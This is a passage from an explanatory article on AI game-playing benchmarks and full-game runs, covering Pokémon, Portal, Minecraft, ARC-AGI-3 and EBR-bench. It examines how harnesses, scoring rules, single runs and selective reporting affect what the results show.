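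Gemini completed 36 tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 35. Ouyang and colleagues ran the whole suite ten times with two Qwen models and found that average progress typically varied by 0.5 to 1.1 points from run to run. If the leading models' scores vary as much, their order could easily change in a repeat.

The choice of controls hardly affected the overall scores. For the five models that used both kinds, average progress differed by less than two points. Text descriptions, by contrast, produced large gains in Sokoban. Together, these results suggest that these models have more trouble understanding the screen than turning a decision into key presses, but this is weak evidence because the two suites use different games and models. Giving GameWorld's agents the state information that its scoring code already collects could test this directly.

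More memory made little difference either. When Qwen3-VL-235B's prompt included its last two rounds of play instead of none, its progress rose from 30.0% to 30.6% with named actions and fell from 30.3% to 28.7% with keyboard and mouse. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a list of clicks and key presses means little without the intention behind each one, but differences this small could also be ordinary variation between runs. The added memory clearly slowed play, increasing the time per step from 5.5 to 8.6 seconds with named actions and from 7.2 to 12.8 seconds with keyboard and mouse.

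### What the clock does

*VideoGameBench* tests agents on ten Game Boy and MS-DOS games, which keep running while the model generates its next action. To measure progress, the harness compares the screen with checkpoint images from walkthrough videos. An agent that reaches a checkpoint gets credit for the share of the video before that point.

In May 2025 the researchers published results for seven models. The best two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each completed 0.48% of the suite on average. In the version that pauses for each answer, the figure was 1.6%. Pausing seems to have more than tripled their progress, but the paused version has only three test games. In the real-time version, each of the two models reached one checkpoint in one game, Kirby's Dream Land, worth 4.8%:

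4.8 / 10 games = 0.48        4.8 / 3 games = 1.6

Agents that reached only that same checkpoint would produce both published averages, so the averages don't show that pausing helped. They also don't show that speed is irrelevant, because the score is too coarse to detect an improvement when agents barely get past the opening of a game. The scores come from one run per game, although results varied little in a separate check with Gemini on three games.

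Even more strangely, two models using keyboard and mouse scored higher in GameWorld's real-time version than in the version that pauses while they think. Qwen3-VL-235B completed 17.1% of tasks in real time and 14.1% with pauses, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-30B completed 15.6% and 12.9%. The higher scores reflect extra playing time rather than better play. Both versions allow 100 actions, but in real time the game keeps running while the model thinks. At 6.2 seconds per step, the larger model's 100 actions cover more than ten minutes of play in real time, but less than a minute in the paused version. Ouyang and colleagues therefore advise against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

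A direct comparison would need both versions to run for the same amount of game time. A limit on actions favours a slow model if the game rewards staying alive or lets progress build up on its own, and a limit on time favours a fast one. In Pan and colleagues' tests, a slow reasoning model did better than a fast one with the game paused and far worse with it running, which is clearer evidence of how delay hurts performance.

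### A common harness or the best one

VideoGameBench also has the strictest rules for a common harness. Agents may receive raw frames and a basic description of the controls and objectives, but no overlays, game-specific hints or information from the game's memory. These rules are meant to test how well a model can interpret the screen and act on it without help. Every model gets the same support, so the ranking can't be decided by how well someone built tools for one of them.

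A shared harness can still suit one model better than another, as Orak's GPT-4o settings may have done. A very plain harness can also make a suite so hard that its scores don't distinguish between models. In LMGame-Bench, 40% of the results with the modules off were no better than random play, and most VideoGameBench scores were zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach the first checkpoint in Pokémon Crystal, but VideoGameBench notes that a Gemini model finished the related Pokémon Blue with pathfinding tools, hints and memory.

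The argument for a rich harness is that people use models with tools and notes, so a test should allow both. Lmgame Bench's *Leaderboard* invites developers to replace the standard agent with their own, and Orak accepts new harnesses as well as new models. A success shows what the model can do with that support, but a failure is harder to interpret because a better harness might have led to a win.

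A rich harness can also do the task a researcher wants to test. Luo and colleagues therefore argue that comparing agents requires knowing which parts of each agent handle perception, planning, memory and action.

If developers build their own harnesses, a ranking also reflects how much time and money each spent. A fair contest would give every team the same budget and access to outside information. Those limits still matter when the model writes its own harness, as Astra did for NetHack.

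A common harness is better for comparing models, and a rich one is better for finding out how far a model can get. Testing the same model with both can also help explain its failures. In LMGame-Bench's Candy Crush, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cleared 126 sweets with the modules off, about as many as random play, and 484 with them on. It could evidently choose good moves once it had a readable board and a record of its play. GPT-4o scored zero in Sokoban even with both modules on, so misreading the picture cannot have been its only problem. *ARC-AGI-3* likewise has scores from a standard harness and an adapted one.

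## Pokémon, Portal and Minecraft: single playthroughs of whole commercial games

Most test suites use short stretches of play because long ones are expensive. Since 2025, hobbyists and laboratories have also let agents play whole commercial games, for days or weeks, until they finish or get stuck. Anyone can understand what it means to finish a famous game, but it is less clear what the result shows about the model, because each run has its own harness and usually happens only once.

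### The Pokémon runs of 2025

In the Pokémon role-playing games, the player explores a world, collects and trains creatures, defeats eight gym leaders for their badges, and then faces the game's champions. Much of the difficulty for a model is finding its way and remembering what to do next.

On 28 March 2025, an independent developer named Joel Zhang began streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue. Zhang's harness gave the model pathfinding tools, hints and memory, and he kept changing it as problems came up. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) puts that first run at 813 hours. A second run, with the finished harness left unchanged, took 406.5 hours, but it also used a newer preview version of the model, which may explain part of the improvement.

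*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) lists several other public runs. Anthropic's Claude used 35,000 actions to get through a small part of the game. OpenAI's GPT-5 finished in 6,470 steps, and Gemini 3 Pro in 173 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 got as far as Victory Road, a cave just before the final battles. These results don't show which model plays best, because they are reported variously in hours, steps and places on the map, and the runs used different Pokémon games and harnesses.

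### The same route for everyone

Karten and colleagues organised the PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at NeurIPS 2025, to put such runs under common rules. In its speedrunning track, agents play the opening of Pokémon Emerald as fast as they can, through 15 milestones that end with defeating the first gym leader. Every agent gets the screen and a few facts about its team, such as levels and health, but no information about puzzles or moving obstacles. The game keeps running while the agent thinks. Agents are ranked by the milestones they reach, then by time.

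| Player | Time to beat the first gym (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 0:18 |
| Heatz, the winning team | 0:40 |
| Average human player | 1:22 |
| Fastest team to use a language model throughout | 1:29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness, average | about 2:24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | 6:25 to 20:45 |

Only six of the 22 teams with valid entries finished the route. Heatz used a language model to divide the task into subgoals and write a script for each one. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks through reinforcement learning. The resulting specialised player no longer had to wait for a language model at every step. The second-place team used reinforcement learning alone and took nearly twice as long.

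Ranking the teams by actions instead of time would change the order. The team Deepest came fifth by time but needed only 649 actions, the fewest of all, compared with 1,608 for Heatz. If the game had paused for each answer, Deepest might have won.

The teams brought their own harnesses, so the competition compares whole agents. To compare models, the organisers ran five in a single harness with pathfinding, notes, and separate helpers for battles and puzzles. Without such a harness, the leading models made practically no progress. General coding tools such as Claude Code did better, but over thousands of decisions they lost track of where they were in the game.

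Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, even though the harness and route were the same, so a single run may not be representative.

In a second track, agents fight Pokémon battles against each other. Specialised players did best there too, and 13 of the 16 places in the finals went to teams that built on the organisers' reinforcement-learning programs.

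The common rules make the results comparable but cover only a small part of the game. Karten and colleagues stopped at the first gym to keep costs reasonable, so the results don't show which agents could finish Pokémon Emerald.

### Portal with the clock stopped

In September 2026, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra play Portal, a puzzle game in which the player gets through rooms by opening linked holes in the surfaces. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the run took 3,336 tool calls and would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's usage prices, although a $200 subscription covered it.

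The game stayed paused while the model generated its next sequence of inputs. The harness then sent those inputs to the game and let it run. With the pauses cut, the video lasts about two hours, so each tool call accounts for roughly two seconds of play on average.

Astra received the player's exact position along with the screenshots. This may have helped a lot, since models playing Atari games often misjudged where things were on the screen. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* reports that the model had no walkthrough or scripted help. But Portal came out in 2007 and its solutions are widely available online, so Astra's training data probably included some of them. CozyBlaze advises against treating the run as a benchmark.

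### Three ways to kill a dragon

Minecraft has no compulsory goal, but players usually count defeating the Ender Dragon as finishing the game. The testing company Vals AI let GPT-6 Astra play for 141 hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, Astra got further than any AI system before it. A creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest holding Astra's most valuable items and the bed where the player returns after dying. Astra later spent several hours growing potatoes. An agent that has lost its equipment needs food, so the farming may have had a practical purpose, although the article treats it as a very human loss of motivation.

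A month later, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, described a run that did reach the end. They put four agents into a randomly generated world and gave them one objective, to defeat the dragon. Each agent controlled a player by writing short programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots. A program might send the player to certain coordinates to mine all the iron within 16 blocks. The agent then read a text report of what had happened and wrote the next program. The agents talked through the game's chat and kept shared notes, and the game did not pause for them.

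The team won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. The agents lit a portal to the Nether, the game's underworld, within two hours. They then needed more than six hours to bring back blaze powder, an ingredient in the "eyes" that point the way to the dragon's world. One agent burned to death while carrying twelve portions of it.

A thrown eye flies towards the nearest stronghold, an underground building that contains the portal to the dragon. One agent threw an eye from each of two places, P₁ and P₂, and recorded the directions of flight, u₁ and u₂. It then solved

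P₁ + t₁u₁ = P₂ + t₂u₂

for the distances t₁ and t₂ at which the two lines cross. The crossing point was 1.3 km from the team's village and only 43 metres from the portal room.

The fight took up half of the run. The dragon killed players 69 times, and crystals on tall pillars kept restoring its health. Any guide to the fight explains that the crystals must be destroyed first, but the agents did not work out how to do this until about 21 hours into the run. They climbed stacks of dirt and punched the crystals, and the dragon died 39 minutes after the last one broke. The agents' delay resembles the NetHack games in which models made mistakes they could explain when asked.

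Faldor and colleagues disclose the help the agents had. Mineflayer gives the exact position of every nearby block and creature, even behind solid rock, and the dragon's internal state. A plug-in plans routes. The researchers also set the difficulty to Easy, which makes monsters do less damage. The agents also had a web-search tool. The researchers found no sign of web sources in the programs, the chat or the report of a fifth agent that watched the game, but a search made outside the game might not show up in any of these.

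In September, two hobby projects had also reported killing the dragon. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent played on Normal difficulty with 37 ready-made tools. The other combined a planner with a model that selects actions, and played on Peaceful difficulty in a fixed world that speedrunners use. The DeepMind team calls its run the first full completion by AI agents without pre-scouted worlds or game-specific tools written by people. That may well be true, but the Claude agent faced more dangerous monsters, so the three wins can't be used to rank the models.

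Human players typically take 45 hours to finish Minecraft. The Gemini team took 27 hours, but it had four players, so its total play time was about 109 hours.

The run suggests that general coding agents have become better at long tasks. Karten and colleagues had found that such agents lost track of a Pokémon game well before beating the first gym, whereas the Gemini agents in this run sustained a plan for more than a day. Part of the difference may come from the interface, since they could write programs and read text instead of pressing buttons and interpreting a screen.

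### Cyberpunk from the screen alone

Lumine 2 had none of these aids. Zou (2026), in *Lumine 2*, describes an agent that sees only the screen, uses the keyboard and mouse, and plays in real time. It finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a large action game, in 23.7 hours. Human players take 27.3 hours on average, according to Faisal (2026) in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*.

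Faisal reports that the agent is based on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, and chooses an action five times a second. It runs on a single consumer graphics card, which it shares with the game. To make this possible, the agent keeps the last 24 seconds of play in detail and a sparser record of the several minutes before that.

Lumine 2 learned from more than 10,000 hours of gameplay in 134 games. That makes it more general than a player trained on one game, but it had far more practice at playing than Astra or Gemini. Its training included Cyberpunk 2077 but not the expansion Phantom Liberty, whose main story it also finished. Finishing the expansion is better evidence that it can handle new situations, although the expansion has the same controls and combat as the base game.

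| | Portal | Minecraft | Cyberpunk 2077 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | GPT-6 Astra | four Gemini 4 Argon agents | Lumine 2 |
| Input | screenshots and player position | text from the game's internal data | screen only |
| Output | short sequences of inputs | programs | keyboard and mouse |
| While the model thinks | game paused | game running | game running |
| Playing time | about 24 hours, mostly pauses | 27.2 hours | 23.7 hours |
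| Estimated model cost | $571 | $520 | runs on one graphics card |

The Minecraft and Cyberpunk runs test almost opposite abilities. The Gemini agents had to make a long plan and turn it into working programs, but did not have to interpret images. Lumine 2 had to see, aim and react, while the story and on-screen markers showed it what to do next. Zou finds that the agent's recurring failures come from memory and learning during play, and that controlling the game is no longer its main problem.

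For companies that test games, the choice between the two designs depends on the game. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) notes that an agent like the first Lumine can test fast combat, where timing matters, but needs a specially trained model. An agent that reads the game's internal state can use existing models, even for a game that isn't out yet.

Playing times are hard to compare even for the same story. *Lumine* (2025), the paper on the first version, describes the Mondstadt story in Genshin Impact as five hours long. Lumine 2 took 14.3 hours to finish it from a new account. The newer agent is unlikely to play three times as slowly, and a new account probably has more to do before it can continue the story.

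### What one completion proves

One completed run is enough to show that the system can finish the game under the conditions of that run. For a game as long as Minecraft or Cyberpunk, this is a substantial finding, because a lucky guess can't explain 27 hours of steps that depend on earlier ones.

But, like Astra's NetHack win, this is a single run, so it gives little evidence of how often the system would succeed. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

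What a completion shows also depends on how forgiving the game is. A Minecraft player who dies can come back and try again, so the Gemini team could lose to the dragon dozens of times and still win. In NetHack, the first death would have ended the run. A Minecraft completion is therefore better evidence of persistence than of careful play.

If a model completes a game with aids, that is not evidence that it could do so without them. In the PokéAgent results, models that finished the route with a harness made almost no progress without one. Faldor and colleagues likewise expect that playing Minecraft from the screen would be much harder.

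There is also a selection problem, because people are more likely to publish a run that succeeds. Suppose that 20 people each try an agent once and that it has a 5% chance of finishing. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If 20 people each run the same agent once and it finishes the game for only one of them, the public will probably hear only about the success. Even a careful account of that run would not show that the agent usually fails unless the other 19 people also reported their results.

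Faldor and colleagues state that their run was the first they launched, which helps readers judge whether it was picked from several. Vals AI's report of a run that ended badly is just as useful. For Lumine 2, Faisal notes that the published material gives no success rates for individual games and no count of retries, so 23.7 hours could be a typical time or the best of many. Live streams such as Zhang's offer some protection against selective reporting, since viewers know about the attempt before its outcome is known.

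### Timing agents that all finish

Once several models can finish a game, completion no longer shows which is better. *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori et al., 2026) therefore measures how many frames, or updates of the game's picture, agents take to reach a goal in each of nine games, and compares the results with human world records. In Pokémon Blue, the goal is the first gym badge.

| Player | Frames | Game time at 60 frames a second | Multiple of the record |
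|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | 11 minutes | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 minutes | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes | 11.8 |

All three models would get full marks for completion, but their times show that they differed widely in efficiency and that even the best had much room to improve. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, got stuck before the badge, so this kind of test still needs milestones for agents that don't finish.

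The order of the three models is less certain than it appears in the table, because Fujinuma and colleagues give only one time for each. Grok's time was three times as long as Opus's, but two runs of the same model in the PokéAgent Challenge differed by about the same factor.

SpeedrunBench also has an offline version, in which the agent writes out the complete sequence of button presses for a run instead of responding to the screen. The game replays the sequence, and the agent learns whether the run reached the goal and how many frames it took. The agent can then edit the sequence, normally for 200 rounds. It either starts from scratch or improves an existing run.

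Starting from an existing run could be a handicap. In a level of the platform game SuperTux, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed 1,918 frames when it started from nothing, but when it started from a slow run of 9,498 frames, it only got down to 9,428. Other models also tended to refine the slow route instead of looking for a new one. When the models could try up to 200 versions in each round, they abandoned the slow route, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 1,847 frames, within 7% of the world record.

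GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record in a Super Mario Land level after trying about 220,000 sequences over 114 hours. As with the Brute in the Atari experiments, this tests search more than play. A human speedrunner also practises many times, but must then perform the whole run live.

In Pokémon, the offline version does not distinguish between the models. All of them started from Opus 5's run and none improved it by more than 1%, so they all ended at nearly four times the record.

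This also weakens the suite's test for contamination. Gemini 2.5 Pro once expected to need tea at a point where its version of Pokémon requires a soft drink, a sign that it was recalling another version. To see whether such knowledge affects scores, Fujinuma and colleagues compared Pokémon with Tuxemon, a similar but much less famous open-source game. Across ten models, the rankings in the two games had a correlation of −0.18, which they take as consistent with popular games being in the training data. But the Pokémon ranking rests on differences of less than 1%. If those differences are mostly chance, as they may be, the ranking would not predict results in Tuxemon even if no model had read about either game.

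## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games scored by the number of actions

A model that plays Pokémon or Portal may have been trained on a guide to the game. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem with 135 small puzzle games written for the test, most of them secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that measures how far AI systems are from learning as people do, released the test in March 2026. Its two earlier tests used static puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. In ARC-AGI-3, nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal.

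### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game accepts some of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts.

According to the foundation's report, *ARC-AGI-3*, players need only basic ideas that people acquire early in life, such as that objects persist and collide, that things fall, and that some objects pursue goals. The designers leave out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also check that the games differ. Two games are probably too similar if one program that solves both is less than half as long as two separate solutions.

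Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. Random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, although the designers are more lenient with tutorials. In one public game, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries.

Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private": the foundation uses them to test commercial models, so it has to send them to the companies' servers. It keeps a further 55 fully private for its annual competition. The foundation made the hidden games different from the public ones because it suspects that companies trained their models on huge numbers of puzzles like those in its earlier tests. In one of those earlier tests, Gemini 3 Deep Think matched numbers to the correct colours, although the prompt had not explained which number stood for which colour.

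### What people could solve

At a testing centre in San Francisco, 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. A game entered the test only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level the first time they played it. ARC Prize released the human data, which covers 458 participants, alongside *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

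The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people are known to have solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### Counting actions

An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it took compared with a person:

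level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

The human baseline is the median number of actions taken by testers who completed the level. If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, the agent scores (20/40)² = 0.25, so it loses three-quarters of the credit by taking twice as many actions.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. An agent that matches the human on the first four levels and takes twice as many actions on the fifth gets

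(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 15 = 0.75

If the agent had failed the fifth level, it would still have scored 10/15, or 0.67. Finishing the hardest level slowly therefore adds only 0.08 to its score.

An agent can earn a small bonus on a level by using fewer actions than the human, but its score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it has completed. (The report describes a maximum of 115% for a level, but its formula squares that figure and gives 132%.) The total score is the average over all games. To save money, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, since finishing at that limit would earn 4% for the level.

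The foundation chose to score efficiency because scoring completion would reward blind trial and error. In a 2025 preview competition, the two best entries tried as many different actions as possible to find a winning combination. The winner, which used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, scored 12.58%. Counting actions penalizes this kind of search and allows a direct comparison with people.

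The comparison with people counts only actions in the game, not the thinking between them. A person may click on something just to see what happens, because that is quicker than working it out, while a model can write pages of reasoning before each move. The testers also had little reason to save actions, because their bonus depended on solving games. An agent that uses fewer actions than a person has learned from less experience, but it may have spent far more effort on each action.

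### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among frontier models at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. An agent that finished only the tutorial in every five-level game, as efficiently as a person, would score 1/15, or 6.7%. Opus 4.6's score therefore equals finishing about four tutorial levels with that efficiency across the 55 semi-private games.

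The table shows later results as well. The standard harness and the provider adapter differ in what a model can remember between steps.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
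| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79%, later 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 79% for Fable 5.2 comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The higher figure comes from results the foundation published on 4 December, as reported in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for the same model, presumably with the adapter.

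The GPT-6 Astra run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, or about $475 per game, and the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. Both are well above the limit of $10,000 per run in ARC Prize's testing policy. Under the same policy, each score comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two between models may be due to chance.

Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. TNW had made the same mistake in its launch coverage.

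### What the model remembers between steps

A reasoning model generates private reasoning before it answers. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could still see a record of its past moves and the short comments in its answers, but not the reasoning behind them.

The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the conversation could hold about 42 pictures. In one public game, people need about 50 actions for the sixth level alone. A model playing as efficiently as a person could therefore have the start of a level dropped from its record before finishing that level.

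The provider adapter uses the model maker's own system for managing memory. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and summarises old history instead of deleting it, a technique called context compaction. The adapter doesn't explain the game or suggest a strategy.

This matters a lot in a game without instructions, because most of what the player learns isn't visible on the screen. Suppose the model infers that a block moves only when two others touch. If it doesn't write this down in its answer, it has to infer the rule again at the next step, and it may get it wrong or repeat the experiment. Repeated experiments lower the score because each one adds actions and the formula squares the loss of efficiency. Losing a rule from an early level can also stop the agent from finishing the last levels, which count the most.

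Results at different levels of reasoning effort support this explanation. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives these scores and costs for Astra, and TNW adds the adapter's score with no reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.7% |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
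| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard harness, more reasoning raised Astra's score by 24 points. It also lowered the cost, because Astra finished games in fewer actions. With the adapter, more reasoning made almost no difference, so the extra reasoning in the standard harness probably went mostly into recovering what the model had already worked out.

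The gap reflects both unfinished games and slower play. Astra played 220 games with each harness at the four settings from medium to maximum, and TNW reports that it solved the same game at the same setting with both harnesses in 167 cases. Astra solved nearly every game with the adapter, so it must have left dozens unfinished with the standard harness. In the games it solved with both, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and was about 3.7 times as fast.

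The same changes had helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

### Was the standard harness unfair?

Before OpenAI's experiment, the ARC Prize Foundation had read the low scores as evidence of poor reasoning. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the analysis found three recurring patterns of error. When OpenAI studied GPT-5.6 Sol's games, that model also seemed confused, but OpenAI traced much of the confusion to the harness. Rerunning the two older models with their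 reasoning retained would show how many of their errors also came from the harness.

The foundation kept the harness plain because it wants to measure how well a model handles a new problem, not how skillfully people prepared it for one test. In the foundation's trials, a harness that Duke University researchers had built around three public games raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of another game from 0% to 97.1%. On a different game, the model scored 0% with and without the harness, so support tailored to a few games evidently did not carry over reliably to others.

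OpenAI's two settings, by contrast, are ordinary features of its products and do not depend on the game. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted this distinction in response to OpenAI, according to the website Noqta. He would bar harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general settings available to every customer. Since September, the foundation has published scores from both harnesses and labelled them separately.

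The adapter is closer to the way people took the test, since they could remember their own thoughts. But each company designs its own adapter, so a comparison between companies also compares their memory systems. In the December results, Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% on the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra was slightly ahead with the adapter.

NVIDIA (2026) reports that AVO, a much more elaborate agent system, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. AVO also manages tools, so this result doesn't show how much Opus 5 would gain from better memory alone.

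### Learning new rules or practising for the test

These results may show that models can now learn the rules of an unfamiliar game while they play. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra supports this reading. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. In its notes, it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves.

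Both the new model and better memory made a large difference. Better memory explains the gap between Astra's two scores, but not its lead over earlier models. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score from less than two months before. With its reasoning retained, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3%, while Astra scored 99.9% with the same kind of support. Those two scores come from different sets of games, but the difference is too large for that to be a likely explanation.

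Some of the improvement on the standard harness may come from better note-taking. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the standard prompt now invites the model to carry notes forward. A model that knows what to write down loses less information when its private reasoning disappears. This ability is useful but distinct from discovering rules.

Training on similar games is harder to rule out. The test games are secret, and the foundation requires companies not to retain any data from the tests, but a company could still generate thousands of games in the same style and train its models on those. The foundation calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and warns in its report that it can raise scores without improving a model's performance elsewhere.

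To look for overfitting, the foundation compares scores on the public and semi-private games. This check is limited because the foundation's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. The March report describes the public games as "materially easier", while the testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's standard scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the March report. The comparison also reveals little about a model that solves nearly every game, and it could miss a company's training on look-alike games, which might raise scores on both sets.

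The foundation's competition shows that a smaller system can score highly with preparation, without using a frontier model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open Qwen model that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran for nine hours on one graphics card without internet access. The agent tests its ideas with short bursts of actions, then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files. Frieder did not train it on the test games, but one of the selected submissions used a model further trained with reinforcement learning. Faisal reports that the competition's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Without such preparation, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 5.81% in the foundation's own tests in autumn 2026. The models and harnesses differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of preparation.

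Frieder's agent and Astra still had to discover the rules of each hidden game for themselves. Training on similar games might teach an agent which experiments to try and what kinds of rules to expect, but it would not reveal the solution to a new level. The results are therefore strong evidence that agents can learn the rules of small, unfamiliar puzzle games during play, but weaker evidence of a general ability to learn new things. TNW quotes the foundation as likewise "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence, the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a person can).

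The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of discovering existing rules. New games from other designers, with different screens, controls and kinds of rules, would test more directly whether models learn unfamiliar games in general. A company that had practised only for ARC-AGI-3 would have much less of an advantage on those games.

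## Earthborne Rangers and Slay the Spire: practice, luck and prior knowledge

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out a short puzzle game the first time it plays. Many tasks take longer to learn, and people get better at them by trying again. EBR-bench, a test from the research group Epoch AI, measures whether agents do the same. An agent plays the same part of a long card game ten times, and only the last two attempts count.

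### Ten attempts at an obscure game

In Earthborne Rangers, the player explores a wilderness, gets past obstacles and completes missions. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains the choice of game. Few people know it, so models are unlikely to have memorised it in training. It consists almost entirely of cards, so a model that reads images badly can still play well. It is also long. The part used in the test takes an experienced player two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

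Each playthrough covers the first five days of a campaign that normally lasts 20 to 25. The agent has to discover the 21 objectives, which are a mixture of missions, rewards and notable events. The harness provides a shortened rulebook, a tool for looking up cards, a picture of the map and a route planner for models that cannot read the picture. The prompt also includes the fact that an expert has reached 20 of the 21 objectives, which shows that a high score is possible.

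The agent's history reaches 250,000 tokens several times in a single playthrough, and each time it is compacted. Compaction can lose precise facts, so the agent has to write them in its notes, which remain available throughout. Since the model itself does not change, learning in EBR-bench depends mostly on writing useful notes and acting on them.

Epoch now usually repeats the sequence of ten playthroughs five times for each model. The score for a sequence is the better of its last two playthroughs, which favors agents with erratic results. An agent that completes 6 objectives half the time and 12 the other half averages 9, but the better of two playthroughs averages 10.5.

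### How the learning score works

A good result in the tenth playthrough doesn't show that the agent learned anything, because it might have played just as well in the first. Epoch therefore also has the model play only two times, with instructions to score as high as possible immediately:

learning score = best of the last two in a run of ten − best of the two in a run of two

If a model reaches 12 objectives after eight practice playthroughs and 9 without them, its learning score is 3. Both results are the better of two attempts, so the advantage this gives erratic players largely cancels out. The score can be negative if misleading notes make the later playthroughs worse. It also slightly understates what a model learns, because a model with only two playthroughs can still use the first to prepare for the second.

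For comparison, Epoch recruited 15 people from the personal and professional networks of the test's creators in the summer of 2026. Epoch paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a bonus of 25% for reaching 10 objectives or 50% for reaching 15. They played through a text interface built on the same game engine, with a few conveniences such as coloured keywords. Two dropped out early, and the best of the others reached all 21 objectives. The participants' experience with the game varied, so their average does not represent beginners.

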